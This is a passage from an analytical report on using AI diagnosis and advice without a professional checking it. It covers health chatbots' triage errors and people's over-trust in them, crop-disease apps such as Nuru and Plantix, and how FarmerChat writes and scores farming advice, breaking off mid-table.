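Auditing unaided work is sensible but requires many colonoscopies. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4%, a hospital would need about 820 unaided colonoscopies before introducing the software and another 820 afterwards. The Polish doctors averaged 42 each before and 34 after, too few to judge any one of them. A hospital could instead show its doctors recorded colonoscopies in which experts have identified every visible polyp, without boxes marking the polyps, and count how many each doctor finds.

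## Patients who take a chatbot's advice with no clinician involved

When a patient asks a chatbot about symptoms at home, no one else reviews the answer. In a poll by KFF (2026), an American health research organisation, 32% of adults had asked AI for health advice in the past year, and 16% had used it to help decide whether to seek care. About 29% had asked about their physical health, and 58% of those later saw a doctor or other provider about it. About 12% of all adults therefore asked about their physical health and did not follow up with a provider. Worldwide, more than 40 million people ask ChatGPT health questions each day, according to OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026).

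Yam (2026), in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, reports that nearly all users find the chatbots' information helpful. But patients may be poor judges of medical advice. In a small experiment in *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), ten lay people gave similar, favourable ratings to answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, while five physicians saw clear differences in quality.

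### Under-triage and over-triage

A patient often needs to know how soon to get help more than what the disease is called. Under-triage means telling someone to wait when care is urgent, and the patient can die if treatment comes too late. Over-triage means sending someone to a doctor or an emergency department needlessly. The patient may lose a day's pay, get a large bill and have unnecessary tests, and the visit takes up staff and beds that other people need.

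When few of the people asking have an emergency, needless hospital trips will usually far outnumber missed emergencies, just as false alarms outnumber missed cases in tests for a rare disease. A developer could eliminate missed emergencies by having the chatbot send everyone to hospital, but the advice would be useless. A safety test therefore has to report both missed emergencies and needless trips.

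### The same models with and without a patient

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested whether LLMs help people choose the right care. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache, and agreed on the right level of care for each, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 people in the UK to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly an internet search or their own knowledge.

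The models did well when the researchers gave them the whole scenario, and less well when participants described it:

| Model named at least one relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| When given the whole scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| In conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |

Participants who used the models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of their final answers. The control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming one. The models alone chose the right level of care 56% of the time on average. Participants using them did so less than 44.2% of the time, about the same as the control group, and both groups tended to underestimate the urgency.

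On average, the share of cases in which a relevant condition was named fell from 95% to about 69% in conversation, and to less than 35% in the participants' answers. More than half of the drop came after the model had mentioned a relevant condition.

The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16, the first message left out information the model needed, and the participant mentioned more symptoms later in only 7 of those. Some people asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause. Participants also had trouble choosing among the answers. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were relevant. Of the conditions participants finally listed, 39% were relevant, which is little better than picking from the model's suggestions at random.

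The models also made mistakes. Two people sent very similar descriptions of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain. The LLM told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

A more accurate model would make fewer mistakes like that one, but patients could still leave out symptoms or fail to act on the right suggestion. If a perfect model lost the same share of its diagnoses in conversation, participants would still have named a relevant condition in only about 36% of cases.

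A newer model could reduce the loss by interviewing patients better. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) argues that training teaches LLMs to continue the text in front of them, not to identify what is missing from it. This limit does not seem fixed, since Google's AMIE usually listed the final diagnosis after interviewing patients in the Boston study. OpenAI told Axios that its GPT-5 models are more likely to ask follow-up questions (*40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care*, 2026). All three models in the British study are now several generations old, and Bean and colleagues think it is unclear whether newer models' higher test scores will lead to better results with real users.

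Developers cannot find out how well real patients will do with a chatbot by having another LLM play the patient. When Bean and colleagues tried this, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time, and their scores on each scenario did not predict how real people did on it.

### ChatGPT Health and the emergencies it missed

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer product for health questions, in January 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested the product with written cases instead of patients, so the results mostly concern failures of the model. The researchers wrote 30 cases in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as blood tests. They varied each version in 16 ways, for example by changing the patient's race or adding a relative who played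 down the symptoms, which produced 960 responses.

Half of the responses were to cases with only one correct level of care:

| Correct advice | Responses | Correct | Under-triaged | Over-triaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 128 | 35% | Not possible | 65% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 64 | 48% | 52% | Not possible |

ChatGPT Health did better on cases of intermediate urgency. It was correct in 93% of cases where the patient should see a doctor within weeks and 77% where the patient should see one within 24–48 hours. It sent none of the stay-at-home cases to an emergency department, and most of its errors on those cases were recommendations for a routine appointment.

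The 52% figure, which attracted wide attention, comes from only two illnesses. A worsening asthma attack accounted for 28 of the 33 under-triaged responses, and diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a shortage of insulin makes the blood dangerously acidic, accounted for the other five. In a separate check on stroke, meningitis, a severe allergic reaction and a tear in the aorta, none of ChatGPT Health's 128 responses under-triaged the case. The researchers conclude that it recognises classic emergencies but does worse when the danger lies in how the illness will develop.

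The chatbot's crisis warnings were also inconsistent. One patient described thoughts of taking a lot of pills. A banner with a crisis line appeared in all 16 responses when the patient's message gave only symptoms, and in none when it also included normal test results.

### Retests on newer models

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, object that the test did not resemble a real conversation, because ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four letters and could not ask clarifying questions. They gave the original 60 cases to GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They could not test ChatGPT Health itself because it was unavailable in Australia, where they work.

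The rate of under-triage in the same four emergency cases depended heavily on the format:

| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Under-triaged |
|---|---|---|
| Original | One letter | 17% |
| Rewritten as a patient's message | One letter | 21% |
| Rewritten as a patient's message | Ordinary prose | 50% |

ChatGPT Health had under-triaged one of the four cases (25%) in the versions that these models received, so we can't easily tell whether the newer models did better. The 50% figure also makes the prose answers look worse than they were. For example, when the ketoacidosis case included no test results, the models advised patients to check their glucose and ketones, get seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or they could not check. The scoring counted this as care within 24–48 hours. A physician who reviewed two such answers considered them safe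 and appropriate, and doubted that the emergency department was the only defensible choice for the asthma patient.

Across all 60 cases, 60% of the prose answers made more urgent care depend on something the patient had to check or report. A nurse on a telephone helpline might sensibly start the same way, but would stay on the line for the answer. If the patient closes the chat, the plan works only when they have understood it and carry it out. Many of the British participants went wrong at this stage.

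*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested even newer models on questions about breathing problems. Among 50 high-risk responses from each model, under-triage occurred in 4 from ChatGPT-5.5, 8 from Gemini 3.5 Flash and 11 from Grok 4.1. Over-triage rates across all the questions were between 5% and 7%. *Comparison of Diagnostic and Triage Accuracy of Ada Health and WebMD*, an older comparison with emergency physicians' judgments, rated ChatGPT 3.5's advice unsafe in 15 of 37 cases and ChatGPT 4.0's in 8. The two studies used different cases, but their results fit the expectation that better models make fewer triage errors.

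The remaining errors may be hard for a patient to spot. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), the chatbots rated their own confidence as high in all 23 emergencies they under-triaged.

### Explanations that persuade when wrong

A patient who receives a clear answer still has to decide whether to believe it. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied this with 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians. Nature Medicine published the study in August 2026, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*. Each lay participant judged whether each of 12 photographs showed melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) or a harmless mole. An image-recognition program also classified the photographs, getting ten right and two wrong. Some participants saw only the program's answer and its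 confidence, while others also read an explanation written by GPT-4V, an LLM that can interpret images.

| Change in lay people's accuracy | Program right | Program wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer and confidence only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| With GPT-4V's explanation | +13.4 points | −21.1 points |

The explanations made people follow the program more often, whether it was right or wrong. Because it was usually right, people who read explanations gained more (7.7 points against 4.8). By these figures, explanations would help overall whenever the program was right more than about 58% of the time. This calculation treats all errors as equally bad, but calling a melanoma a harmless mole is much worse than the reverse. Most of the overall improvement with AI came from recognising harmless moles.

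The physicians had a harder task because they had to name the disease from a photograph without a list of options. Wrong advice hardly changed their accuracy, which the researchers credit to their expertise. However, without help the physicians named the right disease first in only 11.5% of cases, so their accuracy could not have fallen by 21 points. A group of 320 medical students who did the same task is a fairer comparison, and they deferred to the program more than the physicians did. Experience therefore probably gives some protection, though physicians have accepted wrong advice in other experiments.

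A chatbot can also mislead by agreeing with the patient. Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Difference?*, asked 81 people to choose a diagnosis for written cases, then played them scripted advice presented as coming from an AI. Participants changed their diagnosis in 45.7% of trials when the advice contradicted it and in 1.2% when the advice confirmed it. No medical professional had checked the cases, so the experiment doesn't show whether people changed to better answers. But it suggests that someone who wrongly suspects indigestion will probably stop looking if the chatbot agrees. A chatbot could well agree, since GPT-4 tended to repeat doctors' own diagnoses in the trial by Everett and colleagues.

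### Evidence of actual harm

None of these experiments put a patient at risk, and their error rates do not measure injuries. Fortune (2026) reports seven lawsuits in California alleging that ChatGPT contributed to several suicides and to psychological harm. These allegations are unproven, and they do not show how often people are harmed by following a wrong diagnosis.

Harm from following a chatbot's advice without seeing a clinician is hard to count because a patient who stays at home usually leaves no record of the advice. Raynes and Maese's *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits* reports a Gallup survey of more than 5,500 adults in late 2025. Among people who had used AI for health in the past 30 days, 14% said its advice had led them to skip a visit to a provider, and 11% said it had recommended something they believed was unsafe. Gallup estimates that 14 million adults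 skipped a visit. This seems too high, because only 25% of adults had ever used AI for health, and 14% of that group is about 9 million. Some of the skipped visits were probably unnecessary, and skipping those would have saved time and money without harm.

### Compared with no advice at all

Defenders of health chatbots reply that many users have no doctor to ask. In the KFF poll, 19% of users gave the cost of seeing a provider as a major reason for turning to AI, and 18% (38% of those under 30) said they had no regular provider or could not get an appointment. Willison (2026) quotes an OpenAI executive, Chengpeng Mou, as saying that Americans send ChatGPT about 600,000 health messages a week from places at least 30 minutes' drive from a hospital, and that seven in ten health messages arrive outside clinic hours. Farmers may also turn to a chatbot when they cannot reach an extension agent.

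This is a strong argument for comparing chatbots with what people would otherwise do, not only with doctors. The British study made this fairer comparison. Its control group did just as well as the chatbot users at choosing care and better at identifying conditions, which suggests that the three models tested added nothing to an internet search. The result may not apply to today's models, or to people who would not have searched at all. The alternatives are also changing, since many search engines now put an AI-generated summary above their results.

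People may also treat chatbots more cautiously than critics fear. In *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models*, Yun and Bickmore (2025) found that 30 of 63 chatbot users had followed the health advice, a lower share than among people who used search engines or health websites. But only 12 of the 63 had checked the information elsewhere, also a lower share.

### Whether "see a doctor" is a safeguard

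OpenAI says that ChatGPT is no substitute for professional advice and that its newer models direct users to a professional when necessary. In principle, these referrals restore professional confirmation. But in all 33 responses that under-triaged an emergency, ChatGPT Health told the patient to see a doctor within 24–48 hours instead of immediately.

Advice to see a doctor also loses its value if everyone receives it. ChatGPT Health recommended medical care in 65% of the cases where the patient could have stayed at home, and people who repeatedly receive such advice may learn to ignore it. Others turned to the chatbot because they could not afford or find a doctor, so they cannot follow the advice. Even when a clinic refers patients, some do not go, as the follow-up of IDx-DR's eye-screening patients showed.

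Advice is more useful if it tells the patient where to go, how soon, and which changes mean going immediately, as many of the prose answers in the retest did. Orson Xu, who led the dermatology study, told Columbia DBMI that a chatbot should warn users when not to rely on its answer and help them prepare questions for a doctor instead of giving them a verdict to defend. A health service could have the chatbot pass urgent or unclear cases directly to a clinician, as Utah requires Doctronic's program to do. The patient would not have to find a doctor or remember which symptoms to mention, but the service would need enough clinicians to respond.

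## Diagnosing crop disease from phone photographs

A farmer with a sick crop, like a patient asking a chatbot about symptoms at home, often has no professional to consult. According to *Plant protection application app*, a page from ICRISAT, an agricultural research institute in India, farmers who don't understand a crop problem largely depend on local vendors and follow inappropriate practices. Without a diagnosis app, these farmers may therefore turn to a pesticide seller rather than a plant pathologist.

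The farmer or extension agent photographs a leaf, and the app names a probable cause. Many of these apps use an image classifier, a program trained on photographs that experts have labelled. It scores each problem on its list and reports the one with the highest score. If the real cause is not on the list, the classifier can only give a wrong answer or none. Plantix, an app whose main market is India, began with 30 combinations of crop and problem and now covers nearly 800, according to GSMA's *Detecting and managing crop pests and diseases with AI*. Newer services use vision-language models, which are LLMs that can also interpret images and answer in free text.

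### Why different problems look alike

Leaves show damage in only a few ways, mainly by turning yellow, developing spots, curling or dying. A leaf may turn yellow because the soil lacks nitrogen, the plant has a virus or mites are sucking its sap. Fertiliser corrects a nitrogen shortage, but no spray cures a virus, so the farmer may have to pull up the plant.

*Configurable Multi-Stage Vision Pipeline for Crop Disease and Pest Diagnosis* (Ganesh, Chandrashekar and colleagues, 2026) sorts about 400,000 problems that software had identified in photographs sent to FarmerChat, a service that writes advice for farmers. About 37% were diseases caused by pathogens other than viruses, 36% were insect pests, 10% were nutrient shortages and 9% were viruses. Nitrogen deficiency was the most common label in both India and Nigeria. Some of these labels are surely wrong, but a farmer who treated every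 yellow leaf with fungicide would evidently waste much of it.

A photograph also leaves out things an expert would check in the field, such as the roots and the pattern of damage across the crop. For *AgroGround* (2026), a plant pathologist looked at 159 test photographs, each labelled with the problem it was supposed to show. The pathologist could see that problem in 130 (82%), could not see it in 25 and was unsure about 4. Some of the other 29 may have been mislabelled, but an expert who receives only a photograph cannot always confirm a diagnosis.

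### PlantVillage Nuru and the people who might check it

Cassava is a root crop and one of Africa's staple foods. Its most damaging diseases there are probably two viral diseases, cassava mosaic disease and cassava brown streak disease. Green mites also damage the leaves. PlantVillage, a group at Penn State University, developed the free app Nuru with the International Institute of Tropical Agriculture (IITA) and others to recognise all three problems without an internet connection. The user points the phone at a leaf, and the app draws boxes around affected leaflets and names the problem. After the user has inspected the whole plant, the app gives an overall diagnosis and advice.

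Mrisho, Mbilinyi and colleagues (2020), in *Accuracy of a Smartphone-Based Object Detection Model, PlantVillage Nuru*, compared the app with people who might use it or check it. Ten cassava experts first agreed on a diagnosis for each of 170 photographs of leaves from a Tanzanian farm. Sixty other people then had 15 seconds to diagnose each photograph:

| Average accuracy | Trained on cassava pests and diseases | Untrained |
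|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 86% | 21% |
| Extension officers | 49% | 32% |
| Farmers | 23% | 12% |

The 2020 version of Nuru was right 65% of the time on the same photographs, compared with 40% for the 2018 version. The paper's abstract gives an accuracy of 40–58% for extension officers and 18–31% for farmers. These ranges don't match the averages in the table, but the 2020 version scored higher than both groups by either set of figures.

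The test may understate what farmers know, because someone who can't name a disease may still recognise a sick plant. But many farmers did not notice anything was wrong. In 24% of their mistakes, untrained farmers called a leaf with brown streak healthy.

Extension officers are the professionals most likely to confirm Nuru's diagnoses, but by these figures they would be less accurate than the app. If trained officers replaced all of its answers with their own, errors would rise from 35% to 51%. Officers might still improve on the app if they overruled it only when they were sure, but Mrisho and colleagues did not test people reviewing its answers. The trained researchers could clearly correct many of its errors, but they work at a research institute, so farmers can consult them through Nuru only where there is a mobile network.

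Using the Nuru app did not quickly make extension officers better reviewers. In western Kenya, training raised their average score from 35% to 50%, but after two weeks of practice with the app it was still about 50%.

### Six leaves instead of a second opinion

Mrisho and colleagues also tested Nuru in the field on 300 leaves from 50 plants. It diagnosed only 49% of single leaves correctly. It recognised the disease on 59% of leaves from plants with mosaic disease, but only 21% of leaves from plants with brown streak. Many of these leaves had no symptoms, because brown streak usually appears on the lower leaves, while mite damage is worst on the upper ones. When the researchers used one upper leaf from each of the 15 plants with brown streak, Nuru recognised none of them.

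Checking three upper and three lower leaves of the same plant raised the app's accuracy to 93% for mosaic disease, 93% for mite damage and 73% for brown streak. (The abstract gives a range of 74–88%.) The extra leaves made up for most of the app's misses without a second person looking at the plant.

These figures cover only plants that had a problem. Adding a second upper leaf raised accuracy for mosaic disease from 53% to 93%, which suggests that a plant counted as correctly diagnosed if any one of its leaves was. Under that rule, each additional leaf from a healthy plant is another chance of a false alarm.

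If the app labels a single leaf as diseased with probability *s*, and its answers for different leaves are independent, the chance that it labels at least one of *n* leaves is 1 − (1 − *s*)ⁿ. For six leaves from a plant with brown streak this gives 76%, close to the 73% in the study. The same assumption gives rough estimates for healthy plants and for a stricter rule:

| Plants that the app would label as diseased | One leaf | At least one of six leaves | At least two of six leaves |
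|---|---|---|---|
| Plants with mosaic disease | 59% | 99% | 95% |
| Plants with brown streak | 21% | 76% | 37% |
| Healthy plants | 10% | 47% | 11% |

Requiring two leaves would prevent most of the false alarms and still catch nearly all the mosaic disease, but it would miss most of the brown streak. The estimate for healthy plants is especially uncertain because the study included only five of them.

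Looking at more leaves cannot reveal an infection that has no symptoms. Two experts inspected 75 cassava plants, and a laboratory tested the same leaves for viruses. The experts missed 9 of the 44 plants that had a brown streak virus and wrongly suspected it in 5 of the other 31.

In later field work by IITA, described in *Scaling of digital extension tools (PlantVillage NURU app)*, Wosula, Mbilinyi and colleagues (2024) gave 30 extension officers in Tanzania and Zambia smartphones and trained them to use Nuru. Both the app and the officers often misdiagnosed green mite damage. Extension officers are likely to review the app's diagnoses, and an officer who makes the same mistake as the app will confirm its wrong answer. Peter McCloskey, PlantVillage's lead engineer and a co-author of the 2020 study, told PotatoPro's *Smartphone app Nuru helps farmers control potato and sweetpotato diseases*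 that Nuru had improved significantly since that study, but it could still have a problem with mites even if its overall accuracy is better.

### From tidy photographs to real fields

In early research from 2016, programs trained to diagnose crop disease from PlantVillage's photographs of single leaves against plain backgrounds were about 99% accurate on similar photographs, but about 31% accurate on pictures from the field.

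*AgriPath* (Mooraj, Pantazopoulos and Suglia, 2026) measured this gap with newer models and 65 combinations of crop and disease. It scored the models by F1, which combines the share of a disease's cases that a model finds with the share of its positive answers that are right, on a scale up to 100.

| Model and training photographs | Score on laboratory photographs | Score on field photographs |
|---|---|---|
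| Image classifier, both kinds | 97.1 | 74.6 |
| Vision-language model, both kinds | 92.8 | 78.4 |
| Image classifier, laboratory only | 97.5 | 6.3 |
| Vision-language model, laboratory only | 94.1 | 24.6 |

The classifier is ConvNeXt-Tiny and the vision-language model is Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Some diseases had far more photographs of one kind than the other, which may explain part of the collapse. *TinyCNN* (2026) found another cause by mapping which parts of a picture influenced a classifier. As the classifier's accuracy fell on field photographs, the leaf influenced its output less and the background more.

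Programs can diagnose crop disease very well in fields like those they learned from. Sapkota, Roumeliotis and colleagues (2026), in *Fusing Perceptual Vision Experts with Multimodal LLMs for Explainable Plant Disease Diagnosis*, trained classifiers on pictures a robot took of three tomato diseases in North Carolina. The classifiers were 96.8–99.8% accurate on other pictures from the same trials, but the better of two tested on assorted internet photographs reached only 63.9%. All the late blight pictures came from one field and all the pictures of the other two diseases came from another, so the classifiers may have learned partly to recognise the field rather than the disease.

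Sapkota and colleagues also had LLMs review the answers of two classifiers. On the internet photographs, one LLM raised accuracy to 68.5%. But when an LLM rejected both answers and gave its own, it was right at most 17.6% of the time. The two classifiers disagreed on 42% of the internet photographs but on no more than 4% of the robot's pictures. Disagreement could therefore be an easy way to choose which cases an extension officer should see.

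General-purpose models still have trouble telling similar diseases apart. In *MIRAGE* (2025), a test based on real consultations with agricultural experts, GPT-4.1 identified about 45% of plant diseases. *MACE* (Roy, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) gave a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, photographs of ten crops with a list of possible diseases and their symptoms. The model was right on 42.8% of one set of photographs and 50.7% of another set from separate collections. The researchers shrank the photographs to 512 pixels, which may have hidden fine details.

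Adding written descriptions of four similar cases, with their diagnoses, raised accuracy to 62.2% on the first set and 57.0% on the separate collections. For seven of the ten crops in the separate collections, the added cases corrected 31 answers but introduced 31 new errors. Accuracy tended to fall when none of the four cases had the right disease, much as clinicians do worse when given wrong advice.

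Tests in which someone checks an app's diagnosis beside a living plant are rarer and often small. In *Development of a Cacao Disease Identification and Management App Using Deep Learning* (2026), the app agreed with a technician on 16 of 19 cacao pods (84%), including 4 of 6 with black pod rot. With so few pods, the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from 62% to 94%. Some apps reach farmers without independently published accuracy results. Potato News Today's *PapaDX brings AI-assisted potato crop diagnosis and weather alerts to the field* (2026) found none for PapaDX, which was new at the time.

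In an older and much larger test, experts tried Plantix on 900 cases in India in 2019, according to the PlantwisePlus Blog. The blog belongs to CABI, an agricultural organisation that helped to improve the app. At first Plantix gave the right diagnosis in just over half of the cases. After its developers adjusted the confidence setting so that it could list up to three diseases, the right one came first in 75% of cases and was on the list in 80%. A shortlist helps only if someone can choose from it, and some diseases, such as foot and collar rot in peanuts, are hard to diagnose from photographs.

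### What farmers photograph

Farmers' own pictures are harder to use than most test photographs. Ganesh and colleagues at Digital Green, the organisation behind FarmerChat, examined 1.16 million pictures that users sent to the service, nearly all from Ethiopia, India, Kenya and Nigeria. GPT-4o checked the quality of about 820,000 and rejected 47% of them, more than twice the share that Google's eye-screening program rejected in Thai clinics. Nobody has measured how many of the rejected pictures were good enough to diagnose. Plantix did not return even the crop's name for 27% of the pictures sent to it for diagnosis.

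The researchers then compared several systems on 7,636 photographs of common crops. The last column of the table is calculated from their results:

| System | Diagnosis matched the reference | No diagnosis given | Matched when it gave one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist image classifier | 73.3% | 0% | 73% |
| Plantix | 42.6% | 36.0% | 67% |
| GPT-5.4 | 40.4% | 42.5% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 39.1% | 14.7% | 46% |

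The reference diagnoses came from a vote among five AI models, including GPT-5.4, not from experts. The specialist classifier was trained on the same kind of labels, so it may have scored well partly by repeating those models' mistakes. None of the proposed replacements had yet handled farmers' live queries.

Counting every missing diagnosis as an error makes sense if the farmer has no other source of help. If an extension officer can take the difficult cases, a system that withholds a diagnosis when it is uncertain may be more useful than one that always answers. The officer would need to receive those cases automatically, but FarmerChat's existing system could not send uncertain cases to a person.

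Another model in the study could prompt the user for a better picture. When its tentative diagnosis was fall armyworm in maize, for example, it prompted for a close-up of the rolled young leaves, where the caterpillar and the markings on its head would be visible. Like Nuru's use of six leaves, this collects more evidence before anyone calls an expert. But the model prompted for another picture in 57.5% of cases, including about half of the cases in which it had already identified the crop and problem correctly, so some farmers would probably give up.

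### Laboratory confirmation of regulated pests

Governments use the law to keep out or contain certain pests and diseases, called regulated pests, because an outbreak could harm a whole region. When one is first found in a new area, officials treat the finding as presumptive, meaning suspected, until an official laboratory confirms it.

The European Union's plant health law, Regulation 2016/2031, sets out the procedure for the pests it quarantines:

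1. A commercial grower who suspects such a pest must notify the authorities immediately and take precautions against its spread.
2. The authorities must immediately seek confirmation from an official laboratory.
3. While they wait, they take measures to stop the pest from spreading, such as preventing the grower from moving plants.
4. If the laboratory confirms the pest, they mark out an area around it and try to eradicate it.

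An app's result could start this process but could not justify the last step. For *Xylella fastidiosa*, a bacterium that has killed millions of olive trees in southern Italy, the EU's eradication rules generally require the removal of every plant of the infected species within 50 metres, including healthy ones. A circle of that radius covers about 0.8 hectares, so in a grove with 100 trees per hectare, one false positive could lead to the removal of about 80 healthy trees.

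Most alarms would also be false, as in screening for any rare disease. If 100 of a million photographs showed a newly arrived pest, an app with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99% would correctly flag 90 and wrongly flag about 10,000. The alarms could still help inspectors choose where to take samples, if there were enough inspectors to follow them up.

The procedure also limits the harm from waiting. Officials can hold plants in place on suspicion and release them if the test is negative, whereas felling a tree is irreversible. An ordinary extension service could similarly tell a farmer to isolate a suspect plant at once and wait for an expert before uprooting the rest of the row.

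### What a wrong diagnosis costs

Estimates of crop losses from pests and diseases vary. ICRISAT puts the loss from pests, diseases and weeds at about 40% of crop yield, citing the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization. The PlantwisePlus Blog gives 30–50% for pests and diseases, and Sapkota and colleagues give 20–40% for diseases alone. These figures include losses where the farmer knew what was wrong but could not stop it. None of the app evaluations measured how much of their harvest farmers lost to wrong diagnoses.

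A missed disease can also spread beyond the field where it started. Farmers grow cassava from pieces of stem, so cuttings from an infected plant that passes as healthy can carry the virus into next season's crop or a neighbour's. The two viral diseases threaten the food and income of more than 30 million farmers in East and Central Africa, according to IITA's *New app diagnoses crop diseases in the field and alerts rural farmers*.

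The opposite error often leads to needless spraying. Sapkota and colleagues use the example of a tomato crop worth €50,000. If an untreated outbreak would destroy 30% of that crop and a €500 spray would prevent the whole loss, spraying pays whenever the chance of disease is above 500 / 15,000, or about 3.3%. A grower whose app gives a 10% chance of disease would sensibly spray, although nine out of ten such sprays would be unnecessary. A more accurate diagnosis would change this decision only if it brought the chance below 3.3%.

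That calculation leaves out costs to other people. Each spray kills the vulnerable strains of a fungus or insect and leaves resistant ones to multiply, so the product gradually stops working for every grower in the area. If resistance and pollution cost others €2,000 per spray, the threshold would rise to about 17%, so spraying at 10% would do more harm than good overall. The grower does not pay that €2,000, and a vendor who profits from selling the product has little reason to mention it.

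A false alarm for a virus may lead a farmer to destroy a healthy plant. Suppose 50 of 1,000 cassava plants have mosaic disease, and a farmer pulls up every plant on which Nuru labels at least one of six leaves as diseased. By the rough estimates above, the farmer would remove nearly all the infected plants and about 445 healthy ones. Requiring two such leaves would reduce the healthy plants lost to about 109, but they would still make up more than two-thirds of the plants removed. An expert's visit before the farmer removes any plants could therefore save many healthy plants.

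Mistakes with tree crops take longer to repair because a replacement tree needs years to bear fruit. *TinyBayes* (2026), which presents an app for West African cocoa, warns that a farmer might destroy a healthy tree that the app has labelled as infected with swollen shoot virus. It recommends using the app alongside extension officers but notes that many cocoa farmers lack access to them.

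## FarmerChat and machine-written farming advice

A farmer who knows what is wrong with a crop still has to decide what to apply, how much and when. FarmerChat writes advice on these decisions in reply to questions that farmers ask by text, voice or photo. The non-profit Digital Green launched it after spending more than 15 years helping farmers make videos to teach one another.

### From extension agents to farmers' phones

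Digital Green first offered FarmerChat in 2023 through more than 5,000 government extension agents in five Indian states, as Sharma describes in *How an AI-Based App Is Bridging the Information Gap for India’s Farmers*. These agents visit villages regularly and often come from the same communities as the farmers. An agent could put a farmer's question to the chatbot and change or leave out anything that looked wrong before passing on the answer, which was an informal kind of professional confirmation. Digital Green has apparently not published how often agents changed an answer.

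A version for Kenya started in October 2023. In *Farmer.Chat* (2024), Singh, Wang'ombe and colleagues counted 8,805 users there, including extension agents, ordinary farmers, and "lead farmers" who each pass information to 15–30 others. They considered it an advantage that the chatbot did not depend on human intermediaries, who had limited the growth of earlier services. By July 2026, FarmerChat had reached more than 1.7 million farmers in six countries, according to Digital Green's *FarmerChat V2 is here, and farmers are asking more than ever* (2026).

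In *Ask, and they receive*, Rajaram reports that farmers with little land are less likely to own smartphones, so they still ask their questions through extension workers. The poorest farmers may therefore be the ones whose advice an extension worker still sees first.

For everyone else, local agronomists and vets now regularly check answers that farmers have already received, and Digital Green uses their corrections to improve its models, according to Rural Voice's *Digital Green's AI Farming Assistant Crosses 10 Lakh Users*. A correction can help farmers who ask later, but the farmer who received the original answer may already have sprayed the crop.

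Experts had reviewed more than 25,000 questions and answers by the time *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Conversational AI for Agricultural Advisory* (Singh, Ganesh and colleagues, 2026) was published. Farmers have submitted more than 10 million questions, so the experts have reviewed no more than about one in 400. They give priority to common questions and to answers in which the model had low confidence. About 20% of question types account for 70% of the volume.

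### How FarmerChat writes an answer

The 2024 version used retrieval-augmented generation, in which an LLM receives relevant documents before it answers:

1. Staff collect material from sources that experts have vetted, such as crop guides, research papers, lists of banned chemicals and transcripts of farming videos.
2. Software divides the material into passages and converts each one into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
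3. When a farmer asks a question, the software works out what the farmer wants to know and looks up other information, such as the weather, if necessary.
4. It converts the question into numbers in the same way and selects the passages that match most closely.
5. An LLM uses these passages to write an answer, which the farmer can read or listen to in a local language.

The experts review at the first step, so they cannot catch errors that arise later. For example, the software might select a passage about the wrong crop, or the LLM might change a dose.

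An early version of FarmerChat answered only from the curated material and could not answer many of the farmers' questions, so Digital Green let the LLM draw on other agricultural information as well. Rajaram gives the example of a farmer who has used one pesticide and wants another. FarmerChat can now recommend one even if the curated material does not contain the answer. In that case, no expert has checked the source or the answer, although pesticides are among the riskiest subjects FarmerChat covers.

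The 2026 version asks a clarifying question or two before it answers. This could prevent some mistakes like those in the British chatbot study, where people left out symptoms the model needed.

### Scoring answers against expert facts

Singh, Ganesh and colleagues, who all work for Digital Green, tested whether fine-tuning a model, which means training it further on selected examples, would improve the advice. Four experts, drawn from extension officers, agronomists and farmer trainers, corrected LLM-written answers to questions from Bihar, India. The researchers used 11,966 of these answers, which software split into 110,723 separate facts, about nine per answer. They then trained GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap LLM, to list the relevant facts for each question. A second model turned the list into a friendly reply and added safety precautions.

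To score a new answer, software breaks it into facts and compares them with those in the expert's answer to the same question. Suppose a farmer asks how to apply urea, a nitrogen fertiliser, to rice. The expert facts below come from the paper, and the chatbot's answer is invented:

| Expert fact | Chatbot's answer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Apply 120 kg of urea per hectare | 120 kg per hectare | Recalled |
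| Split it into two doses | Two doses | Recalled |
| Give the first dose 21 days after transplanting | First dose after three weeks | Recalled |
| Give the second dose 45 days after transplanting | Second dose after 25 days | Contradicted |
| Make sure the soil is moist | Nothing | Omitted |

Recall is the share of expert facts that appear in the answer, here three out of five, or 60%. Precision is the share of the chatbot's facts that match an expert fact, here three out of four, or 75%. The omission may lead the farmer to spread urea on dry soil. The contradiction is worse because it leads the farmer to give the second dose nearly three weeks early. A farmer might notice a missing date and ask for one, but a wrong date looks as convincing as a right one.

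Fine-tuning nearly doubled the small model's recall:

| Model | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
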